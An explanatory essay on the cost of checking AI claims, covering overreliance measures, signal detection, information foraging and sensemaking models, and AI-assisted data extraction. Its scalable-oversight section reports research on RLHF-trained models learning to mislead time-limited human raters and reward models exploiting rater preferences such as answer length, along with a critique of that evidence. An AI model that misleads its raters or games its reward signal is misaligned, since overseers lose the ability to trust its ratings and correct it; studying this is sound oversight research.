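# How people can check AI claims at low cost: sources, interfaces and the economics of verification

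## Three ways to use an AI's answer, and what checking it involves

Checking an AI system's output means deciding whether its statements are true, or at least whether a source supports them. Users do this when a chatbot answers a question, and AI developers pay people, called raters, to do it in bulk because their judgements are used to train and test the systems. Checking takes time, and it gets harder as AI systems answer questions that the person checking could not have answered alone. An AI can help by giving its verdict, explaining that verdict, or finding the evidence and leaving the verdict to the person.

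*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used the sentence "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons" in a fact-checking experiment. The sentence comes from a collection that crowdworkers wrote to fool other people, but a chatbot could just as well have produced it. It counts here as one claim, meaning a single statement that someone can judge true or false, or supported or unsupported by a source. It is a slightly awkward example because it has two halves, and an error in either makes the whole claim false.

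A bare verdict on this claim is one word, "true". The checker learns only what the AI concluded. She has nothing to test unless she already knows the answer or how often this system is right about astronomy.

An explanation gives the checker more to look at. The one ChatGPT wrote for the experiment opens with the verdict, names the spacecraft as Voyager 2, dates the flyby to 25 August 1989 and puts the number of known moons at 14. These details come from the same system as the verdict, so a checker who reads only the explanation can do little except look for contradictions. Sometimes that is enough. When Si and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to argue that the same claim was false, it offered proposals for future missions as proof that a second spacecraft had already visited, and it treated 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A checker can reject that explanation without knowing any astronomy,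 but would miss a wrong explanation that had no such errors.

With passages and no verdict, the checker in this experiment saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 188 words each, so she had nearly 1,900 words to read to judge a 13-word sentence. The paper prints part of one paragraph, which describes the spacecraft's approach to within 4,400 km of Neptune's atmosphere and its measurements of the magnetic field. This excerpt shows that Voyager 2 visited Neptune, but not that it was the only spacecraft to do so, and it gives no count of moons. The checker has to find both elsewhere or conclude that the evidence is missing. Confirming "only" is harder than confirming the number of moons, because she needs a passage that explicitly rules out other visitors, which details about Voyager 2 can't do.

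In oracle use, a person takes the AI's verdict as the answer, with or without its explanation. In pointer use, the person uses the AI to find evidence, then reads and judges that evidence themselves. The difference depends more on what the person does than on what is on the screen. Someone who gets an answer with five links and opens none of them is using the AI as an oracle, while someone who reads ChatGPT's explanation and then looks up Voyager 2 in an encyclopedia is using it as a pointer.

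A drawback of pointer use is its verification cost, meaning the time, effort and money a person needs to judge one claim. Participants in the Neptune experiment took about two and a half times as long per claim with passages as with explanations. The extra time is worthwhile only if it leads to better judgements, and "better" needs a careful definition.

### Accepting wrong claims and rejecting right ones

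Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives this as the usual definition, along with a broader one that covers handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. Only cases that fit the narrower definition are easy to count. Underreliance means rejecting an AI's output when it is right.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with an AI from relying on it. An amateur astronomer who sees "true" beside the Neptune claim may have already believed it. To separate the two, most experimenters ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found this design in 20. It also found that researchers disagree about how to score the results. Suppose a person starts out wrong, the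 AI is wrong too, and the person stays wrong. The older scoring method counts this as overreliance, while a newer one leaves the case out because the AI may have changed nothing. The distinction matters less to someone overseeing an AI system than to a psychologist, because the overseer has let a wrong claim through either way.

For oversight, then, two outcome measures do most of the work. The error detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the checker rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct claims that the checker rejects. Overall accuracy, which Raees and Papangelis found in 16 of the 22 experiments, can hide both. An invented batch of 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, makes the problem plain:

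| Checker | Wrong claims rejected (of 10) | Correct claims rejected (of 90) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Skims | 2 | 1 | 91 |
| Reads the evidence | 8 | 9 | 89 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 90 | 10 |

The skimmer has the best accuracy but misses eight errors out of ten. The person who reads the evidence catches eight, but is less accurate than someone who does no checking at all. Which of them is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongly rejected claim, and count the harm from one wrongly rejected claim as one unit. Compared with accepting everything, the skimmer then prevents a net 2*k* − 1 units of harm and the reader 8*k* − 9, so the reader is more useful when *k* is above 4/3. In most oversight work, *k* is probably well above that.

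Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate skill from caution. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Write *H* for the error detection rate and *F* for the false rejection rate. The checker's sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The reader in the table has a d′ of about 2.1 and the skimmer about 1.4, so the reader really is better at telling wrong claims from right ones, whatever the accuracy column suggests. A test that counts only the errors caught, the same paper warns, "rewards suspicion": the person who rejects everything would get full marks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection,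 and lists what stops people from noticing the cues they need. Poor interfaces and too little time are on the list, and so are lapses of attention, motivation and training.

The theory also explains why rare errors are hard to catch. If one claim in ten is wrong, and accepting a wrong claim is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best policy is to reject a claim only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to appear for a wrong claim as for a right one. Reluctance to reject claims is then sensible. When accepting a wrong claim is more harmful, that reluctance is no longer sensible, but people may not adjust.

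*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) gives a real counterpart to the invented table. It reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. In the group for whom only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and taking the majority vote of seven people made the miss rate worse. If each person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. Adding checkers therefore helps only if each is right more often than wrong on the cases that matter.

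The 51% should not be applied to fact-checking, because the students judged cell images rather than written claims and had no sources to consult. The direction of the bias can also vary. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that in other experiments people became more willing to report a target when targets were rare, and that the direction can depend on whether people get feedback after each answer, which people checking AI output often don't.

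### Whether a source supports a claim, and whether the claim is true

So far "wrong" has meant false, but someone checking a claim against a passage is often judging only whether the passage supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs raters to judge only whether an answer represents the source accurately, and to ignore whether the source itself is correct or trustworthy, which it treats as a separate task.

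A source can contradict a true claim or support a false one. An astronomy page written before the discovery of Neptune's fourteenth moon would list only 13, contradicting a true claim that the planet has more. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first. A day later, the AI-written summary above Google's search results was repeating the claim that he had won. Anyone who checked that claim against Germain's page would have found full support for it. In another case from the article, opening the link would have revealed the error. Google's summary reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the organization's own website, which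 lists him among its inductees.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives some idea of how often an answer can be correct without full support from its sources, or wrong despite some support. Oumi, an AI company, assessed Google's summaries for 1,609 factual questions. In 39% of cases the answer was correct and the cited sources supported every claim in the summary. In 52% the answer was correct but at least one claim lacked support. The remaining 9% were wrong, though sources supported about half of the claims in those summaries. Some of these supported claims may well be true, since Oumi scored correctness only on the question asked. AI models judged the summaries and people checked a sample by hand. Google objected that the set of questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches, so the exact shares are open to dispute. The share of correct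 answers without full support is still hard to dismiss, and these answers are awkward to check because the links do not fully confirm them.

Checking whether a source supports a claim usually takes less work than checking whether the claim is true, because the checker only has to read the source. To judge truth, the checker must also decide whether the source is reliable, and sometimes consult a second one. Someone who uses an AI's answer as a pointer to sources can check support directly, but can judge truth only to the extent that the sources are good and they can tell.

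### What happens when raters cannot check

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily judge unaided. Google DeepMind calls this "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it.

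This matters because AI training relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, raters compare or score a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. If raters consistently make the same mistake, the reward model can learn it and pass it on to the first model. Developers also use ratings to decide whether a new model is better than the last, so the same mistake can lead them to see an improvement where there is none.

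A rater who can't check the Neptune claim still has to enter a rating, so she has to go by how the answer looks, such as its length, its confident tone and the exact date in August 1989. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters who are tired or struggle with the content may fall back on the rule that longer is better, and that the reward model then exploits the pattern. They also warn that a rater who gets a persuasive AI explanation along with the answer might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. Google DeepMind has tested one remedy, which is to give human raters the AI's evidence without its verdict. Shah and colleagues' own example of help that works is close to pointer use. No lawyer can quickly verify a contract of several thousand pages, but if a second AI picks out a few lines as flawed, a person can read those lines and decide.

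*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a human with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. After RLHF training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

That result should carry much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code for the reading-comprehension task and found that the reward model was never given the story the questions were about. The model being trained was given so little of it that some 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable. When they gave both models the full text and switched to a newer model, among other changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They repeated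 only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human part, and they still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their correction also illustrates why a checker needs the source, since without the story the reward model could score only how convincing an argument sounded. Part of the accuracy gain, though, must come from the trained model also having the full story.

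Label quality also affects models in simpler systems. When Epping and colleagues corrected crowd labels for the crowd's tendency to miss rare cancerous cells, image classifiers trained on the corrected labels detected those cells better.

### Judgements per minute

Rater time is limited, so pointer use and oracle use have to be compared by rate, possibly correct judgements per minute. This measure works tolerably when true and false claims are evenly mixed, as in the Neptune experiment, because a checker who accepts everything is then right only 50% of the time. It fails when errors are rare. In the batch of 100 claims above, a checker who accepts everything gets 90 right in almost no time, which is a higher rate than anyone who actually checks the claims can reach.

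Errors caught per minute is the better measure there, provided it is reported with the false rejection rate. Suppose the skimmer spends 30 seconds on each claim and the reader two minutes. The skimmer catches two errors in 50 minutes and the reader eight in 200, so both catch one every 25 minutes. But the skimmer leaves eight wrong claims in the batch, while the reader leaves two. Whether skimming is the better choice depends on what else could fill the 150 minutes saved. If three more batches are waiting, skimming all four catches the same eight errors as reading one, and wrongly rejects four correct claims instead of nine. If this is the only batch and a missed error would have serious consequences, reading is worth the extra time.

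## How people choose which sources to open and when to stop reading

A person who checks an AI's answer against its sources must repeatedly decide which link to open next and when to stop reading the current page. Information foraging theory models both decisions mathematically. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed it in the 1990s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, drawing on biologists' models of how animals look for food. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) presented the first version. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) presented a fuller one, which also covers how people guess what a source is worth before they open it.

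The central quantity is the rate of gain,

*R* = *U* / (*T*ₛ + *T*ₕ),

where *U* is the value of the information a person gains, *T*ₛ the time she spends searching for sources, and *T*ₕ the time she spends using the ones she finds. For someone checking an AI, *U* could be the number of claims she settles, meaning that she finds enough to accept or reject them.

Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a Canadian defence research report, restates the 1999 formulas for intelligence analysts. Suppose a searcher comes across λ sources per minute of searching, and each is worth *g* and takes *h* minutes to read. In *T*ₛ minutes she finds λ*T*ₛ sources, which are worth λ*T*ₛ*g* and take λ*T*ₛ*h* minutes to read. Putting these into the formula and cancelling *T*ₛ gives

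*R* = λ*g* / (1 + λ*h*),

which biologists know as Holling's disc equation. As sources become quicker to find, *R* rises towards *g*/*h*, the value per minute of reading, and can't go beyond it. Faster search therefore helps a checker only until nearly all her time goes on reading.

Pirolli and Card used formulas to describe the best strategy for a given environment. They did not assume that people work out this strategy and follow it. People with limited time and knowledge may only come close to it.

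### When to leave a source

In this theory, a patch is a place where information is clustered, such as a document, a page of search results or a chatbot's reply. Pirolli and Card worked out their patch model on Scatter/Gather, a Xerox program for browsing collections too large to list. It sorted documents into about ten groups by text similarity and showed some typical words and three typical titles for each. The user picked the promising groups, and the program combined them and sorted their documents into ten new groups. After a few rounds the groups were small enough for the user to read through the titles.

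Those titles came in no useful order. If a share *P* of them is relevant, and the user needs *t*ₛ seconds to judge each title and another *t*ₕ seconds to copy each relevant one, the average title takes *t*ₛ + *Pt*ₕ seconds. After *t* seconds she has collected

*g*(*t*) = *Pt* / (*t*ₛ + *Pt*ₕ)

relevant documents. This is a straight line. The hundredth title is as promising as the first, so she has no reason to leave a group halfway through. Pirolli and Card argued that the program should put the most relevant titles first, which would bend the line into a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Users would collect more per minute and leave each group sooner. The timings behind the analysis came from only four people, all Xerox researchers and two of them Pirolli and Card themselves, so the 1995 paper is better evidence of how to build such a model than of how people behave.

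The best moment to leave a patch with a flattening curve comes from a theorem that the biologist E. L. Charnov published in 1976. Charnov's marginal value theorem is that a forager should leave when the patch's current yield falls to the average yield of the whole environment, with travel time included in the average. If the next patch is *a* seconds away, the best stay *t*\* satisfies

*g*′(*t*\*) = *R* = *g*(*t*\*) / (*t*\* + *a*).

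Someone who stays longer gains less than she could elsewhere, and someone who leaves earlier spends too much of her time travelling. When patches differ, the same *R* applies to all of them, so it makes sense to stay longer in a rich one.

People follow this rule only roughly. Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Fishing for the Right Words*, asked people to make words out of random letters and let them switch to a new set of letters whenever they liked. The time since the last word, and the gap before that word, strongly influenced when they switched. This is reasonable because people can't directly observe how productive a set still is, and a long time without finding a word is a fair sign that it has become less productive. But the best rule depends on how much the sets vary. If some are much richer than others, finding a word suggests that the set is a good one, which is a reason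 to stay. If all are about equally rich, each word found leaves one fewer to find, which is a reason to switch. People switched in the same way whether the sets varied a little or a lot, which the optimal model does not predict.

Bryant describes similar experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth, whose participants seemed to allow themselves a certain time for a task and extend it a little after each success. In another study, by Duggan and Payne, people skimming a text read each section until they were getting little from it, then jumped to the next. That works well only if the start of a section is a good guide to the rest.

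These habits could easily mislead someone checking a claim. A reader who wants to confirm that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune may find Voyager 2 in the first paragraph, then stop after a minute of finding nothing else useful, before she has confirmed that it was the only one. She could just as easily miss an important qualification in the last paragraph of a source.

### What faster links do to reading time

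Charnov's theorem has a consequence for AI answers with links. Suppose that a checker who has read a source for *t* seconds has a chance of 1 − exp(−*t*/60) of having settled the claim. That makes 63% after one minute and 86% after two. If each source takes *a* seconds to reach, and she gives every source the same amount of time, she settles claims at a rate of

*R* = (1 − exp(−*t*/60)) / (*t* + *a*).

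This is highest when exp(*t*/60) = 1 + (*t* + *a*)/60. If she needs 60 seconds to reach each source, perhaps because the AI gave only a title and she has to search for it, the best stay is about 69 seconds and she settles 0.32 claims a minute. If a link gets her there in 10 seconds, the best stay drops to about 32 seconds and the yield rises to 0.59. The last two rows of this table replace the 60 in the exponent with 30, so that she reads twice as fast:

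| Time to reach a source | Reading | Best stay | Chance of settling the claim there | Claims settled per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | normal | 69 s | 68% | 0.32 |
| 10 s | normal | 32 s | 41% | 0.59 |
| 60 s | twice as fast | 45 s | 78% | 0.44 |
| 10 s | twice as fast | 22 s | 51% | 0.97 |

Faster links raise the yield but also shorten the reading of each source. In the model, the checker leaves 32% of sources without finding an answer when links are slow, and 59% when they are fast. This does no harm there, because another source is always available. But a cited AI answer may offer only one source for a claim, and a checker who leaves it early and then accepts the claim by default has not really checked it.

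Suppose a reader is checking an answer with ten claims, each linked to one source that takes ten seconds to reach. At 32 seconds per source, she settles four claims on average in about seven minutes; at 69 seconds, she settles nearly seven in about 13 minutes. The extra six minutes settle only 0.44 claims a minute, while fresh sources would settle 0.59, so by the marginal value theorem she should spend the time on those instead. But if the three extra claims matter and she has nothing better to check, she should keep reading.

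Faster reading also shortens the time spent on each source, but it raises the chance of settling the claim. Of the two improvements in the table, faster links increase the yield more, while faster reading leaves fewer claims unsettled. The two are easy to confuse in practice. If a link opens in ten seconds but the reader then scrolls for another fifty before reaching anything relevant, all sixty seconds count as time spent getting to the source, not reading it.

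The calculation above unrealistically assumes that a checker reads for a fixed time, even after she finds her answer. With this curve, someone who has found nothing after a minute is as likely to succeed in the next minute as she was in the first, so she would have no reason to give up. Giving up makes sense because the source may not contain the answer. If half the sources don't contain it, and she leaves once she finds it, the best time to give up is about 90 seconds with slow links and 43 seconds with fast ones. These times differ a good deal from the earlier ones, but the best time is still shorter with fast links. None of the experiments above timed people reading an AI's citations, so the shorter reading with fast links is still a prediction.

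### Which sources are worth opening

To model how people choose sources, Pirolli and Card adapted the diet model from biology, which predicts which prey an animal should chase. The searcher ranks types of source by profitability, the value a source gives divided by the time it takes to use. She starts with the most profitable type and adds the next only if its profitability is at least as high as the rate of gain she already gets from the better ones. Under this all-or-none rule, she should either always open a given type of source or never open it, and how common that type is doesn't affect the choice.

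Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's about a woman who runs a small business by email. Each order brings her $10. One junk email in a hundred saves her $10, and every email takes a minute to read, so reading junk is worth 10 cents a minute on average. If she gets one order every four hours, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, including the time she spends waiting for them, so she should read the junk too. If she gets one every hour, she earns about 16 cents a minute and should ignore all junk, no matter how much of it she gets.

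An AI might cite short reference pages that take one minute to read and settle a claim 60% of the time, and long reports that take eight minutes and settle it 80% of the time. The short pages settle 0.6 claims per minute of reading, and the reports 0.1. If the checker needs a minute to find each short page, she settles 0.3 claims a minute from those alone, so she should never open a report, however many the AI cites. Reports are worth opening only if each short page takes five minutes or more to find.

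This advice is good only if every settled claim counts the same. The short page may be a careless copy of original research in the long report. The journalist Thomas Germain's page about a hot-dog championship he invented would rank very high on this measure, since a checker can find support for the claim there in seconds. A checker who cares about truth as well as support has to count a source's reliability as part of its value, but the diet model assumes that value is already known.

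*Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection* (Pirolli, 1997) compared the diet model with records of eight people using Scatter/Gather. The model predicted the number of groups they chose to within about 25%. When the groups on the screen were better on average, the best group that people passed over was also better. This is limited evidence that people become choosier when more good material is on offer, because both measures come from the same set of groups and would tend to rise together even if people chose at random.

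### Guessing what a source holds

People have to guess how useful a source will be before they open it, using cues such as its title or a snippet. These cues are called information scent. In Pirolli's records, eight experienced users researching topics of medium difficulty made 151 choices of which groups of documents to look at. Pirolli used three methods to score how well the on-screen words for each group matched the user's topic, and all three predicted the choices far better than chance. Simply counting shared words did surprisingly well, even though 56% of the groups shared no words with the topic and so all scored zero.

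Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, extended this to the web. They computed the scent of a link *L* for a person with goal *G* as

scent(*G*, *L*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *W*ⱼ *S*ⱼᵢ,

where *i* runs over the words of the goal and *j* over the words of the link. *S*ⱼᵢ measures how much more often the two words occur together in ordinary text than they would by chance, on a logarithmic scale, and *W*ⱼ is the attention a reader gives to each word, which falls as links get longer. Someone looking for "medical treatments for cancer" would therefore be drawn to a link containing "patient" and "dose", even though it repeats none of her words.

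In the first version of their model, a simulated user weighed every link on a page before choosing one. They compared this version with the behaviour of eight people doing two search tasks. In the second version, the simulated user read the links in order and chose the first that seemed good enough, given what it had seen so far. This version matched the behaviour of 74 people better than either the first version or a rule that used only a link's position on the page. If people treat citations the same way, they will often open an adequate source near the top and never look at a better one further down.

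Scent based on word associations measures how closely a page matches a topic. It can lead a checker to pages about Neptune's moons, but a page that lists 13 moons and one that lists 14 have nearly the same scent. She has to read them to find out which one supports the claim.

Cues can also be wrong. Bryant reproduces a hypothetical calculation by Pirolli for someone looking for a page several links away. The number of pages she has to view grows slowly with distance as long as cues mislead her no more than about 10% of the time, but rises sharply above that rate. If every page has ten links, a 10% rate means one misleading link per page on average. That link leads to a page with another misleading link, so new wrong turns appear as fast as she backs out of old ones. A cited AI answer is usually one click away from its sources, so a misleading cue there wastes only one visit. The problem returns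 when a source repeats a claim from elsewhere and the checker has to follow its references to find where the claim came from.

### What changes with a chatbot

Pirolli and Card developed information foraging theory for collections of separate documents. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) ask whether it applies to chatbots. They imagine two people learning about mutual funds. One uses a search engine, compares results by their snippets and each site's reputation, and returns to the results when a page isn't useful. The other asks ChatGPT and gets one answer. Each follow-up question adds to the same conversation, so in the theory's terms he is reading a single patch that keeps growing, and he can't see what else he could have read.

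Charnov's theorem is hard to apply here because it requires a forager to compare her current patch with what she could get elsewhere, and a chat window shows no alternatives. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that people instead rely on trust, an expectation about the chatbot based on its reputation and their own experience with it. On this view, trust replaces the scent that guides people on the web, and also determines how much effort they will put into checking an answer. They also suggest that users miss better and more varied sources because they never learn these exist.

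All of this is conjecture so far. The paper is a thought experiment, although its picture of the ChatGPT user draws on earlier studies and on a laboratory study that was still under way. Its caution about carrying the theory over has some support from earlier work it cites, in which scent did not explain the choices of people who browse the web with screen readers.

If trust does replace scent, it will be a poor guide to what needs checking, because trust in a chatbot applies to the whole answer. Scent differs from link to link, so it can lead a reader to choose one source over another. A reader who moderately trusts the chatbot has no more reason to check the third claim than the seventh, unless something else about the third claim bothers her.

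Chatbots that cite web pages again give readers separate sources to choose from, but readers have different cues for choosing among them. A search engine typically shows a page's title, its address and a few phrases from its text, so most of the cues come from the page itself. In a cited AI answer, the most prominent cue to what a link contains is the sentence next to it, which the AI wrote. If the AI has misread the source, that sentence is wrong and also misleads readers about what the source says. Google's mistaken summary about Yo-Yo Ma, for example, gave readers little reason to open the link that would have corrected it. The AI also chooses which sources to link to.

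In Pirolli's calculation, every cue was equally likely to mislead. In AI answers with citations, the misleading cues are concentrated around false claims, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch. A checker would do better to choose links by cues the AI did not write, such as the site's name or the page's title. This argument follows from how cited answers are put together, and none of the foraging studies above tested it.

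### Checking as a source of fatigue

*Conversations over Clicks* (Kim, Kosakovsky Pond and MacNeil, 2025) describes only one learner, Kim, a PhD student who spent two weeks learning to use a family of AI models of proteins, kept a journal and sent a chatbot 92 queries. Kim knew a good deal about AI and tried to verify what the chatbot wrote. Its replies averaged 208 words, more than six times the length of the queries, and Kim found checking them so tiring that the paper describes "verification fatigue". At one point Kim was correcting and testing the chatbot so much that the conversation drifted away from the task.

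The chatbot's layout was a poor guide to what was worth pursuing. In a tutorial, a bulleted list usually marks what a teacher thought important, but the chatbot listed obvious or wrong material just as readily. Kim relied mostly on prior knowledge, and followed up unfamiliar items that appeared among familiar ones. Some of these leads were good. Another, about using the protein models to compare sequences without first aligning them, looked promising, but Kim could not confirm its details in any outside source. The chatbot also gave December 2022 as the end of its training data instead of December 2023, an error Kim did not notice until the transcripts were being analysed.

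The chatbot was more useful once Kim had a plan for the task. Of the 41 queries after that point, 20 were about debugging code, and the answers to such narrow requests took little work to check. Before Kim had a plan, most queries were exploratory, and the answers took much more work to check.

A study of one person, who was also one of the researchers, can't show how common any of this is. The chatbot was also poorly suited to the task, since it ran on a Llama 3 model that could not look anything up, and the task centred on a protein model published more than a year after Llama 3's training data ended. People using a chatbot with web search probably have less to verify. The point about layout is more likely to apply to them too, since a chatbot can format a wrong answer as neatly as a right one.

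### Information farming

Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, think foraging is becoming the wrong metaphor, and compare generative AI to the invention of agriculture. Instead of wandering between patches, a person plants a prompt, grows the answer with further prompts, prunes what she doesn't need and weeds out errors. She can also "fertilize" the conversation by supplying documents, or save a good prompt and plant it again elsewhere. They expect farming to take less effort than foraging and yield more, because it removes the travel between sources and much of the work of combining findings. They predict it will increasingly replace foraging, though they also call the two complementary.

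This too is a proposal, which Azzopardi and Roegiest support by interpreting existing studies of chatbot users in terms of farming. They do not test whether farmers end up better informed than foragers. In the studies, people wrote longer prompts, asked for shorter or fuller answers and, in several cases, checked whether the chatbot's citations existed. Azzopardi and Roegiest acknowledge risks, including that people may stop thinking critically about the AI's answers or may steer it towards what they already believe.

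Catching errors depends heavily on the weeding. In Azzopardi and Roegiest's illustration, a researcher asks an AI for a list of laws of information retrieval, then tells it that its formula for Bradford's law is wrong and supplies the right one. She can do this because she already knows the formula. Someone who doesn't know it has to look it up or ask the AI to check itself, and accepting the result of that check means using the AI as an oracle. Azzopardi and Roegiest also suggest putting the same question to several AI systems, much as farmers rotate crops. Disagreements would show the user where to look for errors, but a mistake shared by all the systems would go unnoticed.

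Holling's equation also limits how much time people can save by generating text instead of searching for it. Generating text in seconds nearly eliminates search time, but the rate of gain still can't exceed the value of the material divided by the time it takes to use. If the value lies in verified claims, that time includes the verification. Readers who can't recognise errors on sight have to consult other people's pages, which take as long to find and read as they would in an ordinary search.

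## What it costs to assemble evidence from several sources

One good page can settle some claims, but checking a claim such as "most trials of this drug found a benefit" takes many documents. A person has to find the trials, extract the results, put them in a comparable form and work out what they show together. Russell, Stefik, Pirolli and Card (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, call this kind of work sensemaking. They define it as searching for a representation, such as a table or a set of categories, and fitting information into it to answer a question. In a longer draft with the same main title, Russell and Stefik (1993) argued that computer systems built around retrieval neglect the "other 90%" of information work.

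### Finding a structure and filling it in

Someone choosing a laptop might start a table with columns for price and memory and fill it in from reviews. If the reviews keep mentioning bad keyboards, her table has no column for that information, which Russell and colleagues call residue. She adds a column and goes back through the reviews she has already read. People's first structure is rarely right, and they find out what is wrong with it from the residue.

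The cost of sensemaking is then

*C*ₛ = *C*ᵣ + *C*ᵢ + *C*ₗ,

where *C*ᵣ is the cost of finding a representation, *C*ᵢ the cost of filling it in, and *C*ₗ the cost of locating the data, which includes both finding the documents and selecting the relevant parts. The cost of the final task, such as writing the recommendation, comes on top.

Their main case began in 1989, when a Xerox team set out to design a general course on laser printers for the company's technicians. The team had to work out what 21 printers had in common. Each came with 10 to 20 documents of 30 to 300 pages, almost none of them usefully indexed. A lead group spent two months designing a standard form for describing a printer and went through four versions. The first had no place for components or failure modes, so it did not capture differences in how the printers worked. The third did not clearly distinguish subsystems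 from components, so two people could describe the same printer differently.

Three groups then spent five months collecting information and entering it in the forms, at about 190 pages per group per day. A program then grouped similar parts and functions in a few days, and the designers put the resulting concepts in order. Russell and colleagues estimate that extraction and encoding took over 75% of the project's total time. On their timeline, these stages take up about 68%, so the higher figure may reflect how many people worked during those five months.

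### What faster extraction saves

Suppose an AI had done the extraction ten times as fast. If the 75% figure is accurate, extraction would take 7.5% of the original project time and the other work would still take 25%. The whole project would then take 32.5% of the original time, making it about 3.1 times as fast. But someone has to check what the AI extracted. If checking takes 30% of the original extraction time, it adds 22.5% of the original project time, and the project is only about 1.8 times as fast.

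In general, if extraction is a share *p* of the work, the AI does it *k* times faster, and checking takes a share *v* of the original extraction time, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*(1/*k* + *v*)).

With *p* at 75%, this gives:

| AI's extraction speed | Checking time, as a share of original extraction | Speed-up of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | none | 3.1 |
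| 10 times faster | 30% | 1.8 |
| instant | 30% | 2.1 |
| 10 times faster | 15% | 2.3 |
| 10 times faster | 90% | none |

Once extraction is ten times faster, halving the checking time saves more time than making extraction instant. If extraction actually took 68% of the project's time, the first two speed-ups drop to 2.6 times and 1.7 times.

Medical researchers have timed a similar task, copying details from many studies into a standard form, which systematic reviews require. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) tested ChatGPT on 20 studies in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*. Extraction by hand took an average of 36 minutes per study. ChatGPT took 27 seconds, and a person then needed 13 minutes to review its output. Checking therefore took 36% as long as extraction by hand. In a project like the printer course, these timings would give a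 speed-up of about 1.9.

Other trials found smaller savings. In a pilot with two medical researchers, *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports that AI help cut the time per item from 114 seconds to 83, while accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. That time saving would speed up the printer project by a factor of only 1.25. The researchers said the AI's output needed checking but helped them find the right place in the paper quickly, so at least part of the benefit came from using the output as a pointer. A randomized trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, recorded times of 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

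AI can save time on data extraction without making it less accurate. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* covered 63 studies in six reviews that were then in progress. When a person checked the AI's extractions, 9% of the items were wrong, compared with 11% when people did all the work, and the median time saved was 41 minutes per study. The trial used versions of Claude that are now well out of date. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a person who checks every item still has to find and read every passage, so better extraction saves her time mainly if she can safely check fewer items.

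These timings also leave out most of *C*ᵣ, because the researchers already had a form to fill in. Setting up the AI adds some of it back. Sercombe and colleagues went through five versions of their ChatGPT instructions, mostly to make vague steps more specific. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), which tested AI systems on several stages of evidence synthesis, also needed multiple rounds of human-guided prompt changes before the output was consistent. No system it tested did consistently well across screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis.

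### Two loops, or one frame

In 2005 Pirolli and Card combined foraging and sensemaking in a model of how intelligence analysts work. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) describes the model as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, analysts search for material, filter it, and read and extract what they need. In the sensemaking loop, they develop an explanation that fits the evidence. In practice, they mix working from data to theory with working from theory to data. Effort and structure both increase as analysts move from a "shoebox" of possibly relevant documents to an evidence file, a schema, hypotheses and finally a report.

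Rojo's slides on the 2005 paper *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology* list where Pirolli and Card thought tools could help. For foraging, tools could reduce the effort of surveying a large collection before reading closely, scanning for names and numbers, switching attention and running follow-up searches. For sensemaking, they could display more evidence than an analyst can hold in mind, prompt her to consider more hypotheses, and direct her attention to evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses or doesn't fit them.

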